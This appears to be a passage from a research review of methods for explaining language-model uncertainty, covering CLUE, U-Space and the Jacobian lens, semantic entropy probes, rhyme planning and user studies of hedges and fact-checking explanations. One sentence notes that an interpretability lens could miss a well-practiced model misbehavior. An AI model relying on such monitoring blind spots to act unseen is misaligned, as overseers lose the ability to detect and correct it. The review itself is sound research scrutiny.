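| DRUID | Gemma-2-9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE improved the score in every case, but the correlations are small. Even a correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation. If explanations mentioned half of the inserted words, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that the mentioned words changed the entropy by 0.2 standard deviations more, on average, than the others did.

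Four of the six correlations with steering were significant at the 1% level, but the calculation treats all 7,200 insertions as independent, even though each claim contributes 12 of them. If the 12 insertions for a claim carried only as much information as one, a correlation of 0.10 would still be about 2.5 standard errors from zero, but a correlation of 0.03 would be less than one. The improvement on DRUID is therefore more convincing than the near-zero scores on HealthVer.

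Scores were higher in two further experiments on HealthVer. With three passages per claim, CLUE with steering scored 0.13 and the baseline 0.08. With two passages and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, CLUE with steering scored 0.18 and the baseline 0.12. The three ordinary models, also with two passages, scored at most 0.033 even using CLUE with steering. That is well below the reasoning model's baseline, so the choice of model may matter more than the span pairs.

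#### Single words and whole conflicts

Entropy-CCT tests something different from what CLUE explains. Suppose inserting "purple" before "adults" in the second green tea passage makes the model less certain. An explanation that correctly describes the conflict between the trials but omits "purple" counts against CLUE. If the inserted word is inside one of the selected spans, the prompt will contain it twice and the explanation may copy it. Neither outcome shows whether the conflict caused the original uncertainty.

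A more direct test would remove the conflict, for example by changing "showed no difference" to "showed a similar fall", and measure whether the entropy drops. It would then compare that result with the effect of changing a phrase the explanation doesn't mention. If CLUE's explanations are correct, the first edit should lower the entropy more, but the published evaluation doesn't test this.

Errors also occur earlier in the process. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 span pairs from HealthVer. In 35 of them, at least one span was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" for "vitamin D". GPT-4o labeled 129 of the pairs correctly, and 13 of the 21 wrong labels appeared in explanations. With steering, the explanations in the main experiment covered only 15% to 44% of the span pairs.

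People preferred CLUE's explanations to the baseline's, but this doesn't establish what caused the model's uncertainty. CLUE always selects span pairs and prompts the model to explain how they affected its confidence. If the model is uncertain because it lacks the fact that sencha is a green tea, the prompt still steers it toward explaining the uncertainty by agreement and disagreement between the texts.

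### Which causes each method can detect

Each method starts with an assumption about what kind of cause to look for:

| Method | What it changes or reads | Cause it can detect | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain words | Deletes words | Words that favor another label | Information missing from the text |
| XU-RS | Changes token embeddings | Tokens that affect credal width | Why those tokens matter |
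| Input clarification | Adds clarifications | Ambiguity in the whole input | Differences among the remaining causes |
| ShaQ | Adds clarifications to spans | Ambiguity in particular phrases | Redundant clarifications |
| Disagreement analysis | Reads sampled answers | Ambiguity or missing knowledge | Errors that every answer repeats |
| Paraphrases, model versions and samples | Changes one of the three at a time | Sensitivity to each change | Ambiguity that paraphrases preserve; shared knowledge gaps |
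| CLUE | Reads attention between texts | Conflict between passages | Other causes, such as missing knowledge |

The choice of method matters when, for example, two trials of green tea disagree. CLUE can identify the conflict, while input clarification would leave the uncertainty in the part that people often attribute to missing knowledge. Disagreement analysis has no category for conflict, so it would classify the conflict as ambiguity, missing knowledge or both.

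If the claim mentions only "tea", and one trial used green tea and the other black tea, ShaQ can identify "tea" as the word to clarify. CLUE might report that the trials disagree. That is true, but it could lead a fact-checker to look for a third trial when the claim only needs a more specific word. If the model hasn't learned that sencha is a green tea, disagreement analysis is the method most likely to name the missing fact, provided that the sampled answers differ and the second model has learned that fact.

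A fair comparison would start with claims about which a model is confident, then introduce one cause of uncertainty at a time by making a word ambiguous, adding a conflicting passage, or replacing a familiar term with one the model doesn't know. The experimenters would know the correct cause in each case and could check whether undoing the change restored the model's confidence. None of these studies tests its method on all three causes in this way.

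## Measurements inside the model

The methods for locating uncertainty mostly infer its cause from how the model's answers change or disagree. Another approach is to examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The CLUE and receiver-head methods examine attention weights, which show where information could have moved. One can also examine hidden states, which contain the information itself.

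### Hidden states, directions and probes

At each token position, a model keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. At the first layer the list represents little more than the current token. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns it into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

A concept often corresponds to a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers in a hidden state. To measure how strongly a hidden state points in that direction, one multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but in a three-number example, a hidden state of (2, −1, 3) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6.

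A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as whether an answer is right, from the model's hidden states. A linear probe learns one direction and a cutoff. Probes take little compute, but they can pick up information that the model doesn't use, or something that is only correlated with the property. For example, if long questions are harder, a probe for errors might do well just by detecting long questions.

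### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens doesn't need labeled examples. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to translate a hidden state into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. They measure how a tiny change to the hidden state at one position would change the final layer at that position and all later ones, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

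J = average of ∂(final hidden state at t′) / ∂(hidden state at t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a hidden state by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. J is averaged over contexts because a change to the hidden state might promote a word in only one context, while the lens is meant to find the model's general disposition to say it. The older logit lens skips J and applies the output step directly, which works poorly in earlier layers because they represent information differently from the last layer.

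In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the hidden states with an "ant" component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

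Testing only inputs and outputs could not have shown this, because a model that had memorized the association between "spins webs" and "eight legs" would give the same answer without representing a spider. The swap therefore partly addresses Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that behavioral tests don't measure the internal process.

### From words of doubt to directions

Braun and colleagues use the Jacobian lens in the opposite direction, starting with words and finding the matching directions in the hidden state. Their method, U-Space, covers four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. It builds the directions as follows:

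1. Take 61 words of doubt and 348 words of certainty from published lists.
2. Sort both lists into the four categories by comparing each word with a short definition of each category. "Puzzling" goes under ambiguity, "unknown" under incompleteness, "contradictory" under conflicting evidence and "dubious" under general uncertainty.
3. Drop words that are longer than one token, and use the lens to find the direction that promotes each remaining word.
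4. For each category, average the directions for doubt and subtract the average for certainty.
5. Adjust the four results so that they are at right angles to each other.

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups of words have in common. Some of the certainty words, such as "eradicated" and "dignified", are odd choices, but they come from a list that rates how certain a word sounds.

To score a token, U-Space measures its hidden state along the four directions, two-thirds of the way through the network. It scales the four results a₁ … a₄ so that their squares add up to 1, then makes each one positive:

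sₖ = ln(1 + e^(2aₖ))

strength = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄²)

Suppose a token in a trace about the green tea trials has scaled values of 0.7 for conflicting evidence, 0.5 each for ambiguity and general uncertainty, and −0.1 for incompleteness. The scores are 1.62, 1.31, 1.31 and 0.60, so conflicting evidence has the largest share, 33%, and the strength is 2.54.

The shares don't show whether a token is uncertain. If all four scaled values are 0.5, each category has a share of 25% and the strength is 2.63, but if all four are −0.5, the shares are the same and the strength is 0.63. The scaling also discards information about how much of the hidden state lies along these directions, so a token with slight uncertainty can get the same scores as one with a lot.

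For a whole trace, U-Space multiplies the strength at the end-of-reasoning marker by the average token entropy over the trace. This requires no labeled answers or extra samples.

### Predicting errors with and without length

Braun and colleagues tested the trace score on three open-weight reasoning models and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many subjects), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) and TriviaQA. The average AUROC was 71.1%, meaning that the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty score in 71.1% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Trace length alone reached 68.6%, and semantic entropy with ten samples 67.8%.

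A lead of 2.5 points over counting tokens is small. To measure what the score adds beyond length, they sorted each model's answers to each benchmark into ten bins by number of tokens, calculated AUROC within each bin, and averaged the results. The table gives the AUROC in percent before and after this control.

| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 70.1 → 52.1 | 67.7 → 52.7 | 67.8 → 52.3 |
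| Semantic entropy | 68.3 → 65.8 | 69.4 → 68.6 | 65.8 → 63.5 |
| Average token entropy | 68.3 → 66.1 | 72.8 → 68.9 | 60.8 → 62.6 |
| Strength alone | 73.1 → 66.3 | 71.5 → 66.7 | 68.5 → 67.6 |
| U-Space (strength × entropy) | 73.2 → 68.4 | 74.3 → 71.0 | 65.7 → 68.3 |

Before the control, trace length did better than U-Space on Magistral. After it, trace length was close to chance, and U-Space was the best method on all three models, beating the best existing method by 1.9 to 4.7 points. The controlled comparison is therefore better evidence for U-Space than the headline figure. U-Space added less than a millisecond per answer to normal generation, while drawing ten samples for semantic entropy took at least 55 seconds.

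Ordinary entropy comes fairly close to this performance. After the control, entropy alone averaged 65.9%, strength alone 66.9%, and the two together 69.2%, so the internal measurement adds about three points to what the output probabilities provide.

U-Space did much better than a count of the words of doubt in the trace, and it did as well on the 77% of Gemma 4 traces that contained none of those words as on the full set, so it isn't just counting them. Words of doubt also almost never appeared among the top 15 words from the Jacobian lens at the end of the trace, so someone reading only those 15 would have missed the signal.

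### Are the four labels right?

The trace score's ability to predict errors is not evidence that the four labels are correct. The strength formula treats the categories identically, so swapping the names "ambiguity" and "conflicting evidence" would leave every trace score and every AUROC in the table unchanged. The trace score also uses the four directions at only one position, so it doesn't test the labels on individual tokens.

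Braun and colleagues have separate evidence for the labels. They wrote 12 pairs of prompts per category, with one prompt in each pair raising the problem and the other resolving it. In one pair, a morning van holds 40 crates and an evening van holds 64. In the ambiguous version, "it" was three-quarters full, and in the clear version, the morning van was. They averaged the difference in Qwen3.5's hidden states over each category's pairs and translated it into words with the lens. Out of 248,320 tokens, "ambiguous" ranked second for ambiguity and "controversial" ranked second for conflicting evidence. Neither word was in the prompts, and random directions produced nothing readable.

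This is decent evidence that the model represents the problems differently, but the categories overlap. The directions from the prompt pairs for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 with each other, while U-Space forces its directions to have a similarity of zero. The ambiguity direction also promoted "controversial", and the incompleteness direction mostly promoted words like "cannot" and "unable", which could apply to any question without a clear answer.

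The labels on single tokens are harder to believe. In Qwen3.5's answer to whether Hamlet loved Ophelia, U-Space labeled "play" as ambiguity and the closing "her" as general uncertainty. A better test would use prompts with a known problem, such as the van question, and count how often the highest of the four scores matches that problem.

Even perfect labels would not capture a practical distinction, because "incompleteness" covers both information missing from the prompt, which the user could supply, and knowledge the model lacks, such as the fact that sencha is a green tea.

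### Steering toward doubt

To test whether the directions affect behavior, Braun and colleagues added them to Qwen3.5's hidden states:

h′ = h + λ × |h| × u

Here u is one of the four directions, |h| is the length of the hidden state, and λ sets the relative length of the added vector, so at λ = 0.08 the vector is 8% as long as the hidden state. The researchers added it in layers 32 to 54 of 64, either while the model processed the question or during 50 tokens of its reasoning. The model's responses then became hesitant and less confident, even on simple questions.

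U-Space presents these results as individual examples, not success rates. The method nearly guarantees the outcome, because it builds the ambiguity direction from changes that make the model more likely to produce words such as "ambiguous" and "unclear". Adding that direction should therefore produce expressions of doubt. This doesn't establish that the model uses the direction when it is uncertain and nothing has been added. A more informative test would be to remove the direction while the model reads an ambiguous question and check whether it still detects the ambiguity.

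### Probes for semantic entropy

Earlier work trained probes to predict uncertainty directly. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each training question, calculated their semantic entropy, and labeled it high or low. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from a single hidden state. Training requires many sampled answers but no knowledge of the correct ones, and the trained probe needs only one run of the model.

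The probes predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and did only slightly worse when they used the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The many yes-or-no questions in one of the four datasets explain one of the high scores. Such questions allow few different answers and so tend to have low semantic entropy. For a weak model, recognizing the type of question would be enough to get a high score.

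A second experiment makes that explanation less likely in general. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions along with passages containing the answers, its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had not been trained on questions with passages.

The semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On new datasets, they did better than the correctness probes by 2 to 11 points of AUROC, but worse than sampling ten answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to find in hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world.

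All four of their datasets were question answering, so the new datasets were not very different from the old ones. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike the training data. They measured how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the most uncertain ones are discarded, where random discarding scores 0 and the best possible order scores 1. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the better probes scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 after training on a mix of other datasets, and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. The plain probability of the answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57.

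On long answers, the same probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.04, and the probability of the answer did no better than chance. Probes generalized better to new data when a language model graded the answers for both training and testing. New linear probes trained on each dataset still worked, so the hidden states contained information about errors, but in a form the old probes could not use. These probes learned to predict answer quality, so the results don't show how well semantic entropy probes would transfer. Braun and colleagues found similar drops in three probes trained on correctness, whose AUROC fell from 75–82% on the original benchmark to 60–69% on others. These drops are a good reason to prefer directions that don't depend on one dataset.

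Later work extends the idea to other kinds of output. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) groups sampled programs by how they behave when run, and trains probes on the resulting entropy. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses semantic entropy to label the hidden states of a model that searches the web, where the uncertainty may come from conflicting or missing search results. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) addresses a shortage of hard training questions by altering a model to make it uncertain about easy ones. It trains a probe on the altered model, then applies the probe to the original model on hard questions.

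A probe can be accurate even if it measures something the model doesn't use to produce its answers. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study in which changing hidden states along a correctness probe's direction did not consistently make answers more accurate.

### Planning a rhyme

Hidden states can also contain information about text the model hasn't written yet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this with attribution graphs. These break a model's internal state into features that respond to recognizable concepts, and trace how each feature contributes to later features and to the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of that line as well as its ending.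 In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with the Jacobian lens. Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet with "coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the line. When they replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

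Other models may represent the coming rhyme without using that representation. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families and could predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in all three. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a different couplet. This changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models took the rhyme from the earlier rhyme word when producing the rhyming word, and the information at the line break had almost no effect. From the probe results alone, one would have concluded that every model was planning at the line break.

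Other experiments found planning in smaller models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports it in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, for rhymes and for answers in which the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that steering a rhyme changed the words leading up to it in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, it changed them no more than ordinary random sampling did. Both studies used steering, which can push a hidden state further than it would normally go, while Ma and Rui swapped in states from real couplets. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a model could respond to a strong artificial plan without forming one itself.

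### Reading the next paragraph

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tries to decode the whole next paragraph from the hidden state at the preceding paragraph break, using two methods on Llama-3.2-3B. The first copies the hidden state into a fresh run of the model with no other context, and the model then generates text. The second trains a linear map from the hidden state to a summary vector of the next paragraph, which a separate program turns back into text.

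They scored the results by similarity of meaning to the real paragraph. The two methods averaged 0.43 and 0.55, compared with 0.20 for text written with no information and 0.82 for a new attempt with the full context. A model given the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the hidden state was about as useful as those five tokens. The second method got the general subject right 76% of the time but seldom got more than basic details. They also tried to read outlines of the whole response from the state after the prompt, and those results were even worse.

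Most of the information about the next topic appears at the paragraph break. In 20 examples in which Gemma-2-9B wrote about two unrelated topics in turn, text decoded just before the break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 for text decoded at the break. A model can attend to its prompt at any time, so it does not need to carry the next topic through the current paragraph.

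Pochinkov and colleagues count any decodable information about coming text as planning, but they warn that a decoder's output may suggest a plan that the model doesn't have. If a hidden state represents only "an article about heart disease", a decoder could still produce a paragraph on treatment because such articles usually have one. To show that the model uses a plan, one would have to change the plan at the paragraph break and see whether the next paragraph changes to match. They did something close to this by mixing hidden states from two prompts, layer by layer. The layers from about 60% to 80% of the way through the network had the most influence on the topic, but they tested only one pair of topics.

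### What a readout can miss

Many computations don't pass through the part of the hidden state that the Jacobian lens can express in words. That part usually accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" component for "French" while the model read the question. The swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish, even though the lens showed "Spanish" in that case too.

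The lens sometimes misses what the model is computing. When the model wrapped lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the readout, although they did appear when the model was asked how long the lines were. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens could similarly miss a well-practiced misbehavior. It might also miss a bias toward whichever passage comes first, if that bias is a habit the model never needs to put into words.

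The lens also doesn't explain how the model computes what the lens shows. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes it as a tool for finding variables, not algorithms. The lens may also work better on some models than others. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports an unsuccessful attempt to replicate the results on a much older and smaller model than Anthropic's, and Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their results depend on model size.

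The lens's main limitation for explanations in terms of sentences and passages is that it produces single words with no relations between them. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to guess that they belong together. For the green tea claim, a readout of "conflict", "trial" and "pressure" would suggest why the model is uncertain, but not which two statements conflict. A list of important words from the input has the same defect. Gurnee and colleagues have derived similar directions for longer phrases, which would help with "prompt injection" but not with the relation between two passages.

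## Studies of what these explanations do for people

Studies of whether explanations help people make decisions, such as a fact-checker deciding whether to publish a verdict on green tea, have measured different things. Some measure whether people like an explanation. Some measure whether it helps them predict the model, for example by working out what the verdict would be if the second trial had 30 adults instead of 300. Others measure whether it helps them make better decisions, which Sun calls utility and treats as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness. People could give a high rating to a clear paragraph defending a wrong verdict and still make a worse decision after reading it.

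### Ratings of highlights

Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed 88 machine-learning practitioners news articles with MExGen's highlights, next to summaries written by DistilBART. Participants compared methods in pairs, choosing which better explained how the model had generated the summary and which they preferred.

The participants' choices didn't match the deletion tests. For this model and dataset, L-SHAP and C-LIME did about equally well on those tests, and both did much better than PartitionSHAP. But the participants judged C-LIME significantly better than L-SHAP and not reliably different from PartitionSHAP. They also tended to prefer PartitionSHAP to L-SHAP, though that difference wasn't significant after correcting for three comparisons (p = 0.046). With C-LIME, 55% thought that highlights computed from BERTScore explained the summary better, 35% chose highlights computed from the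 model's own log-probabilities, and the rest saw no difference.

The participants knew about language models, but they saw only colored text, not whether deleting it changed the summary. They were probably judging whether the highlights covered what a person would have used to write the summary. A high rating therefore isn't evidence of faithfulness, even when the question is explicitly about how the model worked. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures perception.

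Participants had no clear preference about how much text each highlight should cover. Highlights that mixed sentences and phrases got 56% of the votes and highlights of sentences alone got 44%, a difference that could be due to chance.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose which segments of a text to score. It estimates a Shapley value for each segment and plots deletion and insertion curves for the result. In one example, a model advises a customer against a restaurant. When *CafGa* scores whole sentences, two stand out, one about the restaurant's only dish, steak tartare, and one about the customer's dislike of raw meat. When the user separates phrases such as "signature and only dish" from the rest, the score based on the deletion and insertion curves rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

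Ten people used the tool to make explanations for five kinds of task. Four machine-learning experts then looked at ten sets of three explanations, one made by a person, one by MExGen and one by PartitionSHAP, and picked the most helpful in each set. They picked the person's explanation 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and PartitionSHAP's 8%. Random picks would give each a third, so the preference looks real, but it comes from only about 40 choices by four people. The experts may also have preferred the explanations made by people because their segments fit how people read, even where they describe the model badly. The curves offer some protection against this, because they let a user see when a tidy segmentation is a poor description of the model.

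Novices gave the tool itself 3.0 out of 7 for ease of use but 6.3 for helping them understand the model. Experts gave it 5.0 and 5.8. These ratings call for caution because the survey didn't test whether either group understood the model better.

### The CLUE rankings

Sun and colleagues recruited 12 crowdworkers to evaluate CLUE, their method for explaining uncertainty through agreements and conflicts between passages. Each of 40 claims had three explanations, one from the baseline prompt, one from CLUE and one from CLUE with attention steering. Each participant ranked the explanations for ten claims, giving 120 rankings in all, or three per claim.

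They report that CLUE's explanations came first 67% to 78% of the time and the baseline's 24% to 34%, or about half as often. But these shares add up to roughly 100%, so CLUE's share must combine its two versions. With two of the three explanations in every set, CLUE would come first 67% of the time if the participants ranked at random. The appendix gives average ranks for each version separately (lower is better):

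| Criterion | First place, both CLUE versions | Rank: baseline | Rank: CLUE | Rank: CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73.0% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Consistency | 72.1% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Non-redundancy | 76.2% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Coverage | 72.2% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 67.8% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

CLUE's share for overall quality is almost exactly what chance would give. Its best result, for non-redundancy, is about two standard errors above chance. Both versions have a better average rank than the baseline on every criterion, but by at most 0.22 of a place. If the 120 rankings were random, the difference between two average ranks would have a standard error of about 0.13, so none of the gaps reaches two standard errors. People may slightly prefer CLUE's explanations, but the study is too small to establish this.

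The participants also disagreed with each other. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and 17 of the 20 values were below 0.12. Perhaps the three explanations were about equally good, or people wanted different things from them, or the task was too hard to do carefully. A larger sample would estimate the average preference more precisely, but if people want different things, that average would describe few of them.

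Sun and colleagues' data can't support the mild trade-off they see between faithfulness and plausibility. They base it on the steered version scoring higher on Entropy-CCT but lower on overall quality. However, the difference in overall quality is two places in total across 120 rankings, and the steered version ranked better on three of the other four criteria.

### Predicting the model

None of these studies asked people to predict what the model would do. Zafar and colleagues considered asking this when they compared sentence and token highlights, but decided against it, partly because their classifiers were almost always right, so predicting the model's output would have been nearly the same as finding the right label.

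Asking people to predict the model's verdict on a changed input, for example one where the larger trial has been made smaller, would avoid that problem. People who believe a wrong explanation of the model should predict the new verdict badly, so their accuracy would be better evidence about faithfulness than a rating. The span-pair study measured prediction, but it used a second model instead of people.

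Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell when a model is right. Across two experiments, 301 people read questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Many of the questions were too hard for the participants to answer, so they had to rely largely on the explanation.

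With the models' default explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' length and opened them with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

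This remedy works only if the model's internal confidence is informative. If training has damaged the model's calibration, matching the wording to its probabilities could mislead people more. The effect of length also complicates studies that ask people to rate explanations, since a longer explanation may seem better just because of its length.

### How hedges change reliance

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…" lowered participants' confidence in the system and made them less likely to agree with it. The hedges also reduced overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong answers.

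The exact wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on the answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the shares the paper lists are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. The gap between "pretty" and "fairly" could therefore easily be chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be.

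If people nearly always disregard an answer that begins "I'm not sure", they will also reject correct answers from a model that hedges too often. Hedging improves decisions only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

### Highlights and labeling accuracy

Zafar and colleagues measured decisions instead of ratings by having crowdworkers label film reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. One group saw plain text. The others saw the same text with about 10% of it highlighted, either as separate tokens or as whole sentences, based on a BERT classifier's attribution scores.

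| Accuracy | No highlights | Token highlights | Sentence highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles | 62% | 61% | 65% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentence highlights are significantly more effective than token highlights. People with sentence highlights were more accurate on both datasets, but neither difference (p = 0.03 and 0.10) met the study's significance threshold of 0.017, which was corrected for multiple comparisons. On the articles, people with sentence highlights also worked faster than people with token highlights, though times varied widely within each group.

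On film reviews, people were less accurate with either kind of highlight than with plain text. The classifier was nearly always right, so its bad advice can't be the main reason. Perhaps people skimmed the highlighted parts and skipped the rest, which would hurt most on an easy task that they could do well just by reading.

### Evidence and written explanations in fact-checking

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of written explanation in an experiment with 208 crowdworkers. Each participant saw eight claims with an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could open. One group also got CLUE-generated explanations of the system's uncertainty, another got explanations of the verdict, and a control group got one sentence that restated the verdict and the certainty.

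The system was wrong on half of the claims, and its certainty was below 50% on half. For each claim, participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
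| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Helpfulness (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.70 |

People rated both kinds of written explanation as more helpful than a control sentence that only restated the verdict already on the screen, though even the control got 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness. Their decisions were about the same in all three groups. They used right predictions 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on how often they used the AI (p = 0.164).

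The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one. People accepted wrong predictions 7 points less often with uncertainty explanations than with verdict explanations, a difference that would matter in practice if a larger study confirmed it. However, uncertainty explanations also made people slightly less willing to use correct predictions.

Participants relied most on the evidence, which they said they used in 68% of their decisions. Nearly two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, participants clicked on the sources, which were links to outside pages, only 22% to 28% of the time. Putting the documents on the same screen probably made people more likely to open them, though the tasks also differed.

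Written explanations seem to have partly replaced reading the documents, since people who got them were much less likely to open all of them. Their decisions were no worse, but an explanation might be a poorer substitute when the documents are long or when it quotes them selectively. Warren and colleagues say that access to the evidence helped people evaluate the AI's output. That is plausible, but every group had access, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it.

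The study's design also encouraged people to use the AI. In pilot sessions, participants had unlimited time to judge whether each claim was true or false, and they often read the evidence and paid little attention to the system. Warren and colleagues then changed the question and added the time limit. A professional with an afternoon to check a claim might behave more like the pilot participants.

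Across all participants, those who trusted the system more also used its predictions more (r = 0.43), but the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups differ too little in average trust and use of the system to explain the reversal, so either the overall correlation or the within-group correlations are probably wrong.

### A confusing explanation

One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged this false with 31% certainty, based partly on a headline denying that a professor had said so. According to the uncertainty explanation, the headline contradicts the claim, which raises certainty in the verdict, but its words "never generate" agree with the claim, which lowers it. The verdict explanation is much clearer. Its reasons are that the claim misrepresents a quotation and that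 a turbine at a good site needs at most about three years to generate the energy used to build it.

Most readers would prefer the second explanation, but it doesn't explain why the system was only 31% certain. The first might be confusing because it accurately describes a model that partly treats the quoted words as support for the claim. It might also be confusing because of how CLUE splits sentences. Readers can't tell which from the text, and some participants complained that the uncertainty explanations were contradictory. The second explanation is more useful to a fact-checker who wants to know about windmills, but a developer who wants to know why the model is unsure has reason to look into the first.

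Warren and colleagues also lightly edited the explanations to give them a consistent structure and similar lengths, and added missing details about the text spans and the certainty. Participants saw somewhat tidier text than the method produces. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current systems. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes for people to catch, but its explanations of the remaining mistakes might be more persuasive.

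### What fact-checkers ask for

Unlike crowdworkers, professional fact-checkers have to defend the verdicts they publish. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed fact-checkers for *Show Me the Work* (2025). Many were skeptical of automated fact-checking, though some hoped it would reduce their workload. The fact-checkers expected an explanation to follow the steps a human fact-checker would take. They wanted to verify and repeat those steps, and to learn where the system was uncertain or lacked information. They also valued specific explanations. The researchers advise against leaving out details needed for verification to keep an explanation short.

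The 2026 experiment met only some of these needs. It withheld source names to avoid bias, and participants complained that they couldn't fully trust the evidence without them. Some tried to guess a source's quality from its format and language, and several took statistics as a sign of reliability. A professional would look up who ran and funded the trial.

Fact-checkers can verify a quotation by opening the document, and a comparison of two trials by reading both. These checks show whether the stated reasons are true and support the verdict, but not whether the model used them. That may not matter for a single claim, because a well-supported verdict is publishable however the model reached it. It matters more when a newsroom is deciding how far to trust the system on later claims, since a model that favors whichever passage comes first could cite sound evidence for one claim and fail when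 the order changes.
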